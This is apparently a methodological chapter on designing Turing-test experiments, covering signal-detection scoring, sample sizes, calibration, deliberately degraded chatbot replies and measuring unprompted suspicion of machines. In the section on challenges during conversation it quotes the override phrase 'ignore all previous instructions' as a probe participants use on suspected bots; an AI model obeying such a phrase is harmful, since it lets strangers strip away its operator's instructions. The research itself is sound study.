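A *d*′ of 0.34 means that if we picked one conversation with a person and one with GPT-4 at random, the person would seem more human about 59 per cent of the time. With ELIZA in place of GPT-4, the figure would be about 80 per cent.

The usual measure of bias, *c*, is minus half the sum of the two *z* scores. With people as the signal, a negative value means a leaning towards "human". The value is −0.27 when we compare people with GPT-4 and 0.17 when we compare them with ELIZA. The researchers assigned judges to witnesses at random, and the judges didn't know which kind they would get, so their cut-offs should have been the same on average. The values differ because *c* measures the cut-off from the midpoint between the two spreads, and ELIZA's spread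 is lower than GPT-4's. The difference therefore isn't evidence that judges were more suspicious of ELIZA. Comparing *c* between groups of judges is safe only if they faced the same witnesses.

Some studies treat machines as the signal instead, which reverses the sign of *c* but leaves *d*′ unchanged. *Represented but misread* (2026), which used language models as judges, also checked the theory by changing the order of the answer options and telling the models that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the texts came from AI. Both changes should shift bias but not sensitivity. An experimenter could run the same check on human judges by telling some groups that most witnesses are machines and others that few are.

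### Scoring a choice between two witnesses

In a three-party test, the judge forms two impressions and picks the witness who seems more human. The difference between the two impressions averages *d*′. Its standard deviation is √2, because both impressions vary. This gives

*d*′ = √2 × *z*(proportion correct).

Judges comparing ELIZA with a person were right 77 per cent of the time, so *d*′ is 1.414 × 0.739, or about 1.04. That is close to the 1.21 from the two-party test, although the two percentages are very different. Judges were right only 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt, so *d*′ is 1.414 × −0.613, or about −0.87.

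A *d*′ of zero would mean that the judges' choices were unrelated to who was human. A value of −0.87 means that they were related, but in the wrong direction. If the judges had reversed every choice, they would have been right 73 per cent of the time.

*Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that Turing's test is about whether judges can tell the players apart, not whether they misidentify them. By that standard, GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt did not pass. Jones and Bergen answer that real people also differ in how human they seem, so a machine may resemble an unusually convincing person. An experimenter could test this by having judges choose between two people and checking whether anyone is judged human as often as GPT-4.5 was.

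*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) shows how a negative *d*′ can arise. The study used pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. When GPT-4 was the judge and had to pick the human answer, its *d*′ was −1.11. It treated length as a sign of a human author, although its own answers were usually longer than people's. When it had to pick the AI answer, it used length correctly and its *d*′ was 0.79.

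Human judges' scores also depended on which question they were asked. With answers from GPT-5, they scored 0.77 when they had to find the AI's answer but only 0.27 when they had to find the person's, although the two tasks are logically the same. Experimenters should therefore keep the question the same throughout a study, or vary it on purpose. These scores are not directly comparable with the ones above, because Zhao and colleagues calculated *d*′ from how often judges chose the first answer, without the usual correction for having two answers to compare. Dividing by √2 makes that correction and gives the human judges scores of about 0.54 and 0.19.

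### What pooled figures hide

Combining the verdicts of judges with different cut-offs makes the judges look less sensitive than they are. Imagine two groups of judges, equal in size and both with a *d*′ of 1. The trusting group accepts 93 per cent of people and 69 per cent of machines as human, and the suspicious group accepts 31 and 7 per cent. Together they accept 62 per cent of people and 38 per cent of machines, which gives a *d*′ of about 0.62. Each judge in the 2024 test gave a single verdict, so nobody can separate the trusting judges from the suspicious ones, and the test's *d*′ of 0.34 may understate a typical judge's sensitivity.

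Pooling judgments can also hide skilled judges. If a fifth of judges always picked the human in a three-party test and the rest guessed, the group would be right 60 per cent of the time, the same as if every judge did slightly better than chance. If half the judges were right 70 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent, the average would be 50 per cent even though nobody was guessing.

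*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) calculated a separate *d*′ for each participant to see whether a near-chance average concealed better judges. Without a correction, *d*′ is infinite for someone who makes no mistakes, because the *z* score for 100 per cent is infinite. The usual correction is applied separately to the verdicts on people and on machines, adding 0.5 to the number of "human" verdicts and 1 to the total. A judge who accepts all four people as human and rejects all four machines then gets rates of 4.5/5 and 0.5/5, and a *d*′ of 2.56.

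Individual scores based on a few games are very noisy. In the five-minute three-party test, each participant judged four rounds. If all 158 Prolific workers had guessed at random, about ten would still have got all four right. To show that some judges are better than others, an experimenter has to find more high scores than chance would produce, or test the high scorers again.

The same 2026 study let participants answer "not sure" and left those answers out of the calculation. That is reasonable as long as the experimenter reports how many there were, because a *d*′ based only on the judgments people felt able to make will probably overstate how well they can tell the difference.

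### How many judgments are enough

Prolific workers picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt over the person in 111 of 147 games, or 75.5 per cent. The standard error is √(0.755 × 0.245/147), or about 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 7 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 69 to 82 per cent. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples or percentages near 0 or 100, is 68 to 82 per cent. Both intervals are well above 50 per cent. They account only for chance variation between games, so they can't be used to predict how GPT-4.5 would have done with another prompt.

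The same kind of calculation makes the 2024 result for GPT-4 look less secure. With about 100 games per witness, the *d*′ of 0.34 has a standard error of about 0.18 and an interval from about −0.01 to 0.69. Jones and Bergen report a significant difference between people and GPT-4 (*p* = 0.017), while a simple comparison of the published percentages gives a *p* value of about 0.05. The difference is probably real, but the experiment was too small to measure it precisely.

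Experimenters can avoid this by working out the sample size beforehand. Suppose judges in a three-party test are truly right 60 per cent of the time, and the experimenter wants an 80 per cent chance (the study's power) of detecting that this differs from 50 per cent, using the usual two-sided 5 per cent test. The number of independent judgments needed is

*n* = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)]² / 0.1² = (0.980 + 0.412)² / 0.01 ≈ 194.

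The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 to 80 per cent power. Detecting a rate of 55 per cent instead of 60 would take 783 judgments, because halving the difference from 50 per cent roughly quadruples the number needed. A two-party test needs more judgments than a three-party test because the human baseline must also be estimated. Distinguishing 60 per cent from a baseline of 50 per cent would take about 388 judgments of people and 388 of the machine.

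These numbers are correct only if each judgment is independent. Four judgments from one person provide less information than four from different people, because a suspicious judge tends to be suspicious every time. If each person makes *m* judgments and the correlation between them is *r*, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With four judgments each and a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the factor is 1.3, so the experimenter needs about 253 judgments instead of 194, from 64 people. An analysis that ignored the clustering would give intervals that are too narrow and too many significant results.

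This problem mostly doesn't affect the 147 games with GPT-4.5, because each judge met that version of the machine only once. But participants also served as human witnesses in four rounds, so one person who typed like a machine could have affected several games. In the pilot, nearly half of the 1,979 participants played once, while others played repeatedly.

The standard solution is a mixed-effects regression, a model that gives every judge their own tendency to answer "human" and every witness their own tendency to seem human:

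*z*(chance of answering "human") = *a* + *d*′ × *h* + judge + witness,

where *h* is 1 for a person and 0 for a machine. The model estimates *d*′ while allowing each judge to have a different cut-off, so it also corrects the dilution that pooling causes. It can do this only if judges make several judgments each, preferably of both people and machines. If the experimenter is worried that judges will learn from practice, one judgment per person is cleaner but requires far more people. Zhao and colleagues chose that option and recruited 3,824.

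### When a test finds no difference

A result that isn't significantly different from chance may mean that judges can't tell people from machines. It may also mean that the study was too small, or that the judges weren't trying.

In the five-minute test, GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt beat the person in 32 of 76 games with Prolific workers, or 42 per cent. Jones and Bergen describe the model as indistinguishable from humans because its win rate wasn't significantly below 50 per cent. But judges were right 58 per cent of the time, and the data are compatible with a true accuracy as high as 67 per cent. In the 15-minute test, LLaMa with the persona prompt won 84 of 151 games, also not significantly different from 50 per cent. By the same calculation, the judges' true accuracy was no more than about 51 per cent. This is good evidence that they had no useful ability to spot LLaMa, but we can conclude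 very little from the GPT-4.5 result.

In an equivalence test, the experimenter decides in advance which differences from 50 per cent are too small to matter, for example those under 10 percentage points. If the whole 90 per cent confidence interval falls between 40 and 60 per cent, the experimenter can conclude that judges are practically at chance. The interval is 90 per cent because the method consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5 per cent risk of error. If judges really are guessing, 80 per cent power requires about 215 independent judgments with a 10-point margin and about 857 with a 5-point margin.

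In a two-party test, the equivalence margin should apply to the difference between the machine's pass rate and the human baseline, or to *d*′. In the pilot, judges accepted GPT-4 with its best prompt as human in 49.7 per cent of 855 games. If we treat the games as independent, the 90 per cent interval runs from 47 to 53 per cent, well within 5 points of 50, so the pass rate was equivalent to chance. But judges accepted 66 per cent of people, so *d*′ was about 0.42 and the machine was not equivalent to a person.

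In the 2024 test, the low score of ELIZA, a deliberately weak machine, is evidence that judges were trying, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a smaller difference. For 80 per cent power, the study needed about 18 games with each kind of witness to detect the gap between people and ELIZA, and about 221 to detect the more important 13-point gap between people and GPT-4. It had roughly 100 of each, so it was almost certain to detect the ELIZA gap but had only about an even chance of detecting the GPT-4 gap.

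Paying people to do well also makes a null result more convincing, because it gives them a reason to avoid one. In the two-window test described in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), both the judge and the human witness earned a bonus if the judge identified the human and the AI correctly, and the software checked for inactive players.

Even a convincing null result shows only that the judges could not tell the texts apart, and the texts may still differ. Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, punctuation and typing errors, and it separated GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5 per cent accuracy. Human judges did much worse with the same answers, partly because they still relied on length, which had helped identify GPT-4's answers but was no longer a useful clue.

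### What confidence ratings add

A judge who is almost sure that the witness is human and one who is barely leaning that way both answer "human". The difference matters to someone interested in credibility, as Weizenbaum was. If a machine scores 50 per cent, confidence ratings can show whether the judges were all unsure or were confident but divided. In the 2024 test, judges who took GPT-4 for human gave an average confidence of 73 per cent, which suggests that most weren't just guessing.

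Ratings can also improve the estimate of sensitivity. The experimenter combines each verdict with its confidence into a single scale from "certainly a machine" to "certainly human". The experimenter then calculates how often a randomly chosen person gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen machine, counting ties as half. Statisticians call this the area under the ROC curve. It equals 0.5 if the ratings carry no information and 1 if they separate people from machines perfectly, and √2 times its *z* score gives *d*′. The result doesn't depend on where judges put their cut-off. With ratings, the experimenter can also check whether the two bell curves have the same width, which isn't possible with a single pair of percentages.

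Judges are well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that when they say they are 80 per cent sure, they are right about 80 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen plotted accuracy against confidence for each kind of witness in the 2024 test. More confident judges were more accurate about ELIZA. This trend was weaker for the GPT models and reversed for real people, about whom more confident judges were more often wrong.

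Plotting results separately for human and machine witnesses is a poor way to measure calibration, because judges don't know which kind of witness they have. A judge who says "human" with 80 per cent confidence every time will seem underconfident with people and badly overconfident with machines. It is fairer to group all verdicts by confidence, regardless of the witness, and find the share in each group that were right.

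This share depends on the mixture of witnesses. With equal numbers of people and GPT-4 witnesses, a verdict of "human" would be right 67/(67 + 54), or 55 per cent, of the time at the 2024 rates. In that test, only a quarter of the judges met a person, and the instructions said only that the witness would be a human or an AI. With that mixture, "human" was right about 35 per cent of the time. Judges who assumed an even split would have been overconfident even if they had interpreted the conversations sensibly. An experimenter who wants to measure calibration should tell judges the true proportion of human witnesses.

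The confidence scale also needs care. On the slider in the three-party test, 0 per cent confidence meant a pure guess, which has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Read that way, 73 per cent confidence corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent. It is simpler to ask, "How likely is it that your partner is human?", from 0 to 100, with 50 meaning the judge can't tell.

A judge's overall opinion of their own skill cannot replace these ratings. After the five-minute three-party tests, undergraduates who thought they had been accurate generally had been, but Prolific workers' opinions of their accuracy showed no relationship to how accurate they were.

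## Making the replies worse by known amounts

Weizenbaum wanted to make ELIZA's replies worse in measured steps and predict how many participants would stop believing that a human was typing. The main difficulty is that a worse reply doesn't always look less human.

### The altered scripts of 1969

The first deliberate attempt to make a chatbot's replies worse seems to date from 1969. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who had worked with the Boston hospital group, was by then back at the University of California, Los Angeles, where he had access to LYRIC, a teaching program similar to ELIZA. He and his student William Korn wrote three new versions of a therapist script descended from the hospital's YapYap.

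One version, GABBER, still played a psychoanalyst, but Korn gave it a deliberately ridiculous reply to sentences containing "my". Someone who typed "I'm having problems with my mother" could get "Your what?" The other two versions, PERM01 and PERM02, randomised the program's steps and its replies. Korn wrote that nobody could "logically predict" their answers from what GABBER would have said.

Garfinkel and Korn could have given GABBER to one group and PERM01 to another and compared what the groups believed, but they don't seem to have done so. They wanted to see how people make sense of a conversation that goes wrong, and the surviving runs appear to be their own trials at the keyboard. Randomising everything at once also doesn't worsen the replies by a known amount. "Your what?" is a useless reply from a therapist, but a person who had misread the message might well type it.

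### Changing one feature at a time

If an experimenter tells a language model to give worse answers, the replies may become shorter, vaguer and ruder all at once, and nobody will know which change the participants reacted to. A safer method is to let the model write its normal reply and then use separate software to make it worse. The table lists possible ways to do this for eight features, with example amounts.

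| Feature | How to worsen it in steps | What may change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the last message | Replace 10, 20 or 40 per cent of replies with replies from other conversations | Tone, if the other conversations were very different |
| Memory | Show the model only the last eight, four or two messages | Relevance, when the participant refers back to something |
| Repetition | Send an earlier reply again every twentieth, tenth or fifth turn | Relevance |
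| Factual knowledge | Answer 10, 20 or 40 per cent of factual questions wrongly | Apparent confidence |
| Spelling | Misspell one word in 100, 50 or 20 | Clarity |
| Delay | Add 2, 10 or 20 seconds | The number of messages that fit into the session |
| Length | Limit replies to 40, 20 or 5 words | The amount of information |
| Tone | Use prompts that other people have rated from friendly to hostile | Length and helpfulness |

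Irrelevant replies taken from the same model's conversations with other participants will have normal length, spelling and style. The experimenter also has to decide whether to include the substituted reply in the conversation history given to the model. If it is included and the participant objects to it, the model's next reply may be an apology or an explanation. If it is left out, the model will have no context for the objection, and the participant will probably get a second, unplanned bad reply.

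Random replacement can also give a conversation more or fewer irrelevant replies than intended. If the software replaces each reply with an irrelevant one with a probability of 10 per cent, about 12 per cent of conversations with 20 replies will contain no irrelevant replies (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Replacing exactly one reply in each block of ten avoids this.

### When worse seems more human

Some of these changes make a machine less useful as an assistant but more convincing as a person. Persona prompts work partly by telling the model to show less knowledge and write carelessly. Turing expected something similar, and the imaginary machine in his 1950 article gets a sum wrong. Tone is an equally unreliable guide to whether a reply came from a person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the 2025 version of Jones and Bergen's three-party study, reproduces a game in which the judge picked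 ELIZA as the human over a real person and explained, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile," apparently referring to the person.

Before language models, making a chatbot better usually made it seem more human. In *The impact of chatbot conversational skill on engagement and perceived humanness* (Schuetzler, Grimes and Scott Giboney, 2020), 450 people talked to chatbots with different levels of conversational skill, and the more skilled ones seemed more human. That result probably still holds for a chatbot that can barely follow a conversation, but it is a poor guide to a model that already writes fluently, because judges now associate fluency, knowledge and politeness with machines.

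An experimenter therefore has to measure quality and humanness separately. The format used in *HAL* (2026), a study of a language model trained to seem more human, would suit this. Participants played a doctor, talked to two chatbots that played patients, and marked which was more human-like on a five-point scale from "Certainly A" to "Certainly B". An experimenter could ask a second group which chatbot gave the better answers, and see which features the two groups disagree on.

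### Delay

Delay is easy to control, and researchers have tested it often. In *Faster is Not Always Better*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2018) compared a customer service chatbot that replied almost instantly with one whose delay depended on how complex its reply and the previous message were. People found the slower chatbot more human and were more satisfied with the conversation.

A later laboratory experiment in Karlsruhe suggests that this result depends on whether people have used a chatbot before. The 202 participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. They discussed mobile phone plans with it, and it replied either at once or after an average of 2.3 seconds. They then rated how much the conversation felt like human contact on a seven-point scale. The delay raised the ratings of people who had never used a chatbot by 0.69 points, but lowered those of people who had used one by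 0.51. Few participants in 2026 will be new to chatbots, so experimenters shouldn't assume that a pause still makes a chatbot seem more human when people know what it is. If participants are meant to believe they are talking to a human, the replies still need a delay, because nobody can type a 60-word answer in half a second.

People may take a language model's delay as a sign that it is thinking. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people do writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o, which began each reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The average rating for thoughtfulness was 5.76 out of 7 at 2 seconds, 6.09 at 9 and 6.11 at 20. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 thought the AI was thinking or processing, while others suspected a poor connection or another fault. The delay had no significant effect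 on trust or on how well the model seemed to understand the task.

The experiment shows that the same pause can suggest either care or a malfunction. It doesn't show whether a delay would help a machine pass for a person, because these participants knew they were using an AI. *Explaining the Wait*, a study with 194 participants, suggests that experiments on delay may have conflicting results because people have nothing to help them interpret it, and tests written explanations for the chatbot's speed. Someone who thinks a person is typing can think of their own explanation, such as slow typing or a knock at the door.

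Experimenters should also record the delay that participants actually got. Tan and colleagues excluded 63 people because their typical wait was more than 20 per cent longer than intended. That rule allowed an extra 4 seconds in the group with the longest intended delay but only 0.4 seconds in the group with the shortest.

### Spelling mistakes

*Normality and the Turing Test* quotes Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who ran Turing tests in 2008 and 2012, as concluding that "the occasional spelling mistake seems to add human credibility". In one of their tests, a person wrote stilted messages full of spelling mistakes, and the judge correctly identified the writer as human.

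Controlled experiments don't support this as a general rule. Bührke, Brendel and colleagues, in *Is Making Mistakes Human?*, asked 228 people to book an electric bicycle through one of four chatbots. Two were plain. The other two called themselves Laura, used emoticons and paused before replying, though they also admitted to not being human. One chatbot of each kind made typing errors of the sort people make, such as "Heloo", and never corrected them. The average scores for perceived humanness were:

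| Chatbot | No typing errors | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.33 | 3.85 |
| Humanlike | 6.50 | 5.76 |

The errors lowered the score significantly across both kinds of chatbot. Participants blamed the developer, and one called typing errors a sign of "unprofessionalism". Bührke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Westerman and colleagues in which typing errors also made a supposed chatbot seem less human.

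People may react differently to a mistake if the writer corrects it. Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024), in *Imperfectly Human*, had 518 people answer questions from a simple rule-based chatbot without telling them whether it was a person or a program. In one group, the chatbot typed "helo" for "help" and "talking" for "taking", and corrected each mistake in its next message. In another it left the mistakes uncorrected, and in the third it made none. The average humanness ratings, out of 7, were 4.07 with corrected mistakes, 3.50 with uncorrected ones and 3.45 with none.

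The uncorrected mistakes made almost no difference, perhaps because many people read past them. Of the 173 participants in that group, 66 couldn't correctly say afterwards what mistake the agent had made. But leaving out everyone who failed this check didn't change the results. Bluvstein and colleagues suggest that a correction makes the writer seem attentive and concerned about what others think. Corrections also helped when human research assistants typed the messages themselves. Their average rating was 4.31 if they made and corrected mistakes and 3.58 if they made none.

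Another of their experiments varied what 386 people had heard about the agent. Everyone watched a short greeting appear line by line, either with a corrected mistake or with none:

| What people heard about the agent | No mistake | Corrected mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing definite | 3.14 | 4.97 |
| It was a human employee | 3.78 | 5.30 |
| It was a chatbot | 2.53 | 3.25 |

The correction had the smallest effect on people who knew the agent was a chatbot. This may partly explain why mistakes didn't make the bicycle chatbots seem more human, since their users also knew they were talking to chatbots, although those chatbots also left their errors uncorrected. The humanness score combined several questions, including whether the agent would get a joke, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that more people believed the agent was human.

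Language models have since made spelling a weaker clue to whether a writer is human. In the group chats that Di Maio and colleagues studied, one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, made nearly as many spelling mistakes as people did. Anyone can also tell a model to misspell words. Participants who have heard of this may see a spelling mistake as a trick, and a corrected mistake as a better trick, so experimenters should repeat the 2024 experiments with language models before relying on their results.

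### Irrelevant replies

Galantucci and Roberts (2014), in *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry?*, tested whether people notice replies that have nothing to do with their last message. They first described such a case to 20 students and professors, who all expected people to notice. They then had 40 students chat in pairs about a cartoon. Four times in 15 minutes, the software secretly connected each student for 30 seconds to someone from another pair, who was discussing a different cartoon. Afterwards the researchers told the students that this had happened to half of them, and offered $3 for correctly saying whether it had happened to them.

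After dropping six students whose answers contradicted each other, the researchers found that 21 of the remaining 34 (62 per cent) said their conversation had been crossed with another. This is not significantly different from the 50 per cent that guessing would produce. But guesses aren't always evenly split, so a better comparison is with the 20 other students whose conversations the researchers left alone, of whom six (30 per cent) said the same. If we put the six dropped students back, the figure for the crossed conversations is 26 of 40 (65 per cent). Comparing this with the 30 per cent gives a *d*′ of about 0.9, so the students could detect the crossing to some extent, though far less reliably than people had expected.

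People saw the problem much more easily when they read a conversation afterwards. Four judges read a mixture of transcripts and had to identify the crossed ones. They misclassified only 1 of the 20 crossed transcripts from the first version of the experiment and 4 of the 20 from the second. An experimenter who asks outside readers to rate how odd each reply is will therefore probably overestimate what participants notice while typing.

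People can also notice an irrelevant message without doubting that a human wrote it. These students had met their partners beforehand, so those who noticed could conclude that their partner was distracted. In an experiment on credibility, the partner is a stranger, so participants could also conclude that it is a machine.

### Estimating the threshold

None of these experiments found a credibility threshold. Most compared two or three versions of a partner and asked participants how human it seemed, not whether they believed it was human. Several told participants that it was a chatbot. Nobody seems to have done what Weizenbaum asked for, which was to worsen a supposed human's replies in several steps, find the point at which half the participants stop believing they are talking to a human, and then predict the result for a new group.

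The method is well established in research on perception, where psychologists use it to find, for instance, the faintest sound a person can hear half the time. For irrelevant replies, it could work as follows:

1. Choose five levels, such as replacing 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the replies with irrelevant ones.
2. Assign each participant to one level at random. Someone who has just talked to a very bad partner can't judge a better one with fresh eyes.
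3. Find out at the end whether the participant believed the partner was human.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve to the share of believers at each level, and read off where it crosses 50 per cent.

Suppose that the fitted curve is

*p*(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp((*x* − 20)/8)),

where *x* is the percentage of irrelevant replies and *p* is the share of participants who believe the partner is human. These numbers are invented. The curve gives 92 per cent believers with no irrelevant replies, 78 per cent at a level of 10, 50 per cent at 20, 22 per cent at 30 and 8 per cent at 40. The 20 in the formula is the threshold. The 8 describes how gradually belief falls. If it were 4, the whole drop from 92 to 8 per cent would happen between levels 10 and 30.

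Statistical software can fit the curve by logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds of believing as a straight line. Here the line is 2.5 − 0.125*x*, and dividing 2.5 by 0.125 gives the threshold of 20. With 50 participants at each of the five levels, the threshold would have a standard error of about 1.3 and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 17 to 23.

Testing whether the threshold is predictable requires new participants. At a level of 11 per cent, the curve gives about 75 per cent of people believing they are talking to a human. If another 100 people are all tested at that level, between about 64 and 87 of them should believe it, allowing for chance in both the curve and the new group. A result far outside this range would show that the threshold doesn't carry over to new people. The experimenter should then repeat the test with a new set of irrelevant replies,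 since the threshold may depend on the replies in the first set.

The curve also needs a human baseline. The formula above assumes that almost everyone believes an undamaged partner is human, but judges in the 2024 two-party test judged only 67 per cent of real people to be human. If we multiply the whole curve by 0.67, it falls to 50 per cent at a level of about 11 instead of 20. Participants' suspicion would then make the irrelevant replies look more damaging than they are. We can avoid this by reporting the level at which belief falls to half its starting value, which is about 21 for both curves.

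An S-shaped curve can only fall, so it is also wrong for any feature that helps in small amounts. If a few spelling mistakes made a partner more believable and many made it less believable, the share of believers would rise before it fell, and might cross 50 per cent twice. The experimenter should check the results at each level before trusting the fitted curve.

### When one bad reply affects the next

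The curve depends only on the percentage of irrelevant replies. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that each irrelevant reply makes 16 per cent of the people who still think their partner is human change their minds. If 20 per cent of the replies are irrelevant, a conversation with 20 replies has four irrelevant ones, and 0.84⁴, or 50 per cent, of people still think their partner is human at the end. A conversation with 40 replies has eight, and only 25 per cent still think so. The threshold would then depend on how long people talked, and the experimenter would have to fix the number of replies or report the threshold as a count of irrelevant replies.

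Counting irrelevant replies means assuming that each does the same damage. But a participant who has begun to doubt may start asking test questions, and may read a good answer as something a machine would say. One irrelevant reply near the start could therefore do more harm than three near the end. However, if Weizenbaum was right that people explain away odd replies until the explanations no longer hold, the first few might do no harm.

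People's prior beliefs about their partner also seem to matter. In *Artificial Normality*, Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) argue from two experiments that small errors seem more normal when a chatbot appears humanlike, so people are less inclined to look for a cause and stay more satisfied. Appearing humanlike did not protect the bicycle chatbot in this way. Typing errors lowered the humanlike version's humanness score by 0.74 and the plain version's by 0.48, though the difference between these drops was not significant. The results may differ because mistakes affect satisfaction with a service differently from belief in a human partner.

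An experimenter can test for these effects by keeping the number of irrelevant replies the same and changing their position. Each participant might get four irrelevant replies out of 20, with one group getting them at the start, another at the end and a third at regular intervals. If the groups end up with different shares of believers, a single curve can't describe the results. The experimenter would have to estimate how likely each participant is to stop believing after each reply, given the replies so far.

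What the partner does after a bad reply could matter as much as the reply itself. Some groups could get an irrelevant message followed by "sorry, wrong chat", as if the partner had mixed up two conversations. If this worked like the corrected spelling mistakes, a partner who made the error and apologised might be more believable as a human than one who never made it.

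## Measuring belief without asking for it

To find a credibility threshold, an experimenter has to know whether each participant believed the partner was human. But asking "Was your partner a human or a machine?" can create the doubt it is meant to measure. Most conversations with strangers contain a few things that could suggest a machine, and someone who had never considered the possibility will look back for them once asked.

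Judges in an identification test know before the first message that their partner may be a machine, which changes what they conclude from the same evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a partner sends odd replies that a machine is four times as likely to send as a person is. A judge who knows that half the partners are machines starts with odds of 1 to 1, multiplies them by 4, and ends up 80 per cent sure that this one is a machine. Someone who assumes that one stranger in 50 is a machine starts with odds of 1 to 49 and ends up at 4 to 49, or about 8 per cent. This person has reasoned as sensibly as the judge but doesn't decide that the partner is a machine.

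Judges in identification tests ask questions meant to expose a machine, so these tests can't show how often a machine would fool people who weren't looking for one. To find that out, an experimenter has to measure unprompted suspicion, the doubt that participants form without being told to look for a machine.

### Questioning participants in stages

One method is to say nothing about machines beforehand and then ask questions that move from the general to the specific. For example:

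1. How did the conversation go?
2. How would you describe your partner?
3. What do you think the study was about?
4. Did anything about your partner or the study seem odd?
5. Did you ever doubt that your partner was another participant?
6. Was your partner a person or a computer program, and when did you first think so?

Participants answer each question before seeing the next and can't go back. The experimenter records the question at which they first mention a machine. Someone who describes the partner as "some kind of bot" at question 2 almost certainly became suspicious without prompting, but if the first mention comes at question 6, the question may have suggested the idea.

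Some participants should talk to a real person and answer the same questions. If 35 per cent of those who talked to a program say at question 6 that they talked to a program, and 20 per cent of those who talked to a person say the same (invented figures), only the 15-point difference is due to the program.

### A chatbot with a human body

Corti and Gillespie (2015), in *A truly human interface*, used both direct and staged questions in three studies of what they call echoborgs, people who repeat a chatbot's words aloud as they hear them through a hidden earpiece. The psychologist Stanley Milgram had earlier tried the same method with a person supplying the words instead of a chatbot. In one trial, he fed answers to 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them, and none of the teachers noticed.

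In the first study, 41 judges talked for ten minutes with a person and with Cleverbot, a chatbot that reuses lines from its past conversations, and had to pick the human. All 21 judges who read the replies on a screen chose correctly, as did 18 of the 20 who heard two people speak the replies aloud.

In the second study, 58 participants had to decide whether their partner was giving a chatbot's replies or only pretending to be a chatbot. The replies always came from Cleverbot. Of the 30 participants who read the replies on a screen, 11 thought a person was pretending, compared with 22 of the 28 who sat opposite a person speaking them.

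In the third study, Corti and Gillespie did not mention chatbots to the 41 people who took part. They told them that they would chat for ten minutes with another participant, to help researchers learn how strangers talk when they first meet. The participants spoke aloud, and a researcher in the next room typed their words into Cleverbot or one of two other chatbots. The chatbot's reply then appeared on a screen, or a woman sitting opposite the participant spoke it.

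| | Replies on a screen (21 people) | Replies spoken by a person (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt they had talked to a computer or robot | 14 | 3 |
| Suspected a person who was acting or using a script | 2 | 15 |
| Wrote that the study was about people and computers or robots | 7 | 2 |
| Average rating for how human the partner seemed, out of 10 | 2.95 | 2.70 |
| Average rating for their own comfort, out of 10 | 5.52 | 3.44 |

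A third of the people who read the replies on a screen never mentioned a machine, although every judge who read replies on a screen in the first study picked out Cleverbot. The judges had an advantage because they could compare Cleverbot with a real person. The groups were also small, so 14 out of 21 is compatible with a true share from 45 to 83 per cent, and 3 out of 20 with one from 5 to 36 per cent.

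The study also gave participants some reason to be suspicious. Before the interview, they filled in a questionnaire with a scale from "very mechanical and computer-like" to "very human-like", which may have suggested the answer to some of them. They also spoke aloud to a screen that printed replies, which is an unusual way to talk to another person.

When a person spoke the replies, participants found them just as strange but explained them differently. Some thought the study was about how people react to abnormal behaviour, and others thought their partner was shy or had a disability. They still believed their partner was human, but most no longer believed she was being herself. The two groups rated their partners as about equally human, even though 67 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of the other felt they had talked to a machine. Ratings of how human a partner seems, which most experiments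 on delay and spelling mistakes rely on, are therefore a poor measure of what participants believe.

### Challenges during the conversation

Some participants ask, unprompted, something like "Are you a bot?" Coders who don't know which group a conversation belongs to can record each challenge, its time, and the message before it. They should separate sincere questions from jokes and from tests such as "ignore all previous instructions". They should also note whether the participant asked before the partner had said anything, since such a question can't be a reaction to the replies.

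In the largest study of this kind, *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) searched 75,777 WhatsApp conversations between clients of an Indian crisis helpline and its trained human counsellors. Using a language model, they found 1,157 conversations, or 1.5 per cent, in which the client suspected AI. The share rose from 0.8 per cent in June 2024 to 2.6 per cent in March 2025.

In the 2024 San Diego test, by contrast, judges mistook a third of the human witnesses for machines. People seeking help in a crisis differ from paid judges in many ways, but the gap is so large that a study in which nobody mentions machines can't use the human baseline from an identification test. The threefold rise in ten months is also a reason to run all the groups in an experiment at the same time.

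The model that coded the conversations also labelled possible causes of each suspicion. The most common causes it identified were unanswered questions (231 cases), repetitive replies (188), impersonal replies (161) and long delays (110). Shah and colleagues point out that counsellors might reply in the same way when they are handling several chats or following a standard list of safety questions. An experimenter who makes a chatbot repetitive or slow therefore also makes it more like an overworked person.

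Some clients who voiced suspicion in the helpline study may have been asking about the automated messages that opened many conversations, rather than about the counsellor. A few counsellors may also have used AI secretly, against the helpline's rules. More importantly, people can have doubts without voicing them, so the number of participants who challenge is usually a minimum for the number who were suspicious.

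Surveys can pick up some of these silent doubts. In *RealityTest* (2026), 301 of 503 people in a representative British sample remembered at least one time when they were unsure whether they were dealing with an AI or a human. But this figure doesn't measure how often machines fool people, because someone who mistook a machine for a person and never doubted it would have no such moment to report.

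### Leaving early and other behaviour

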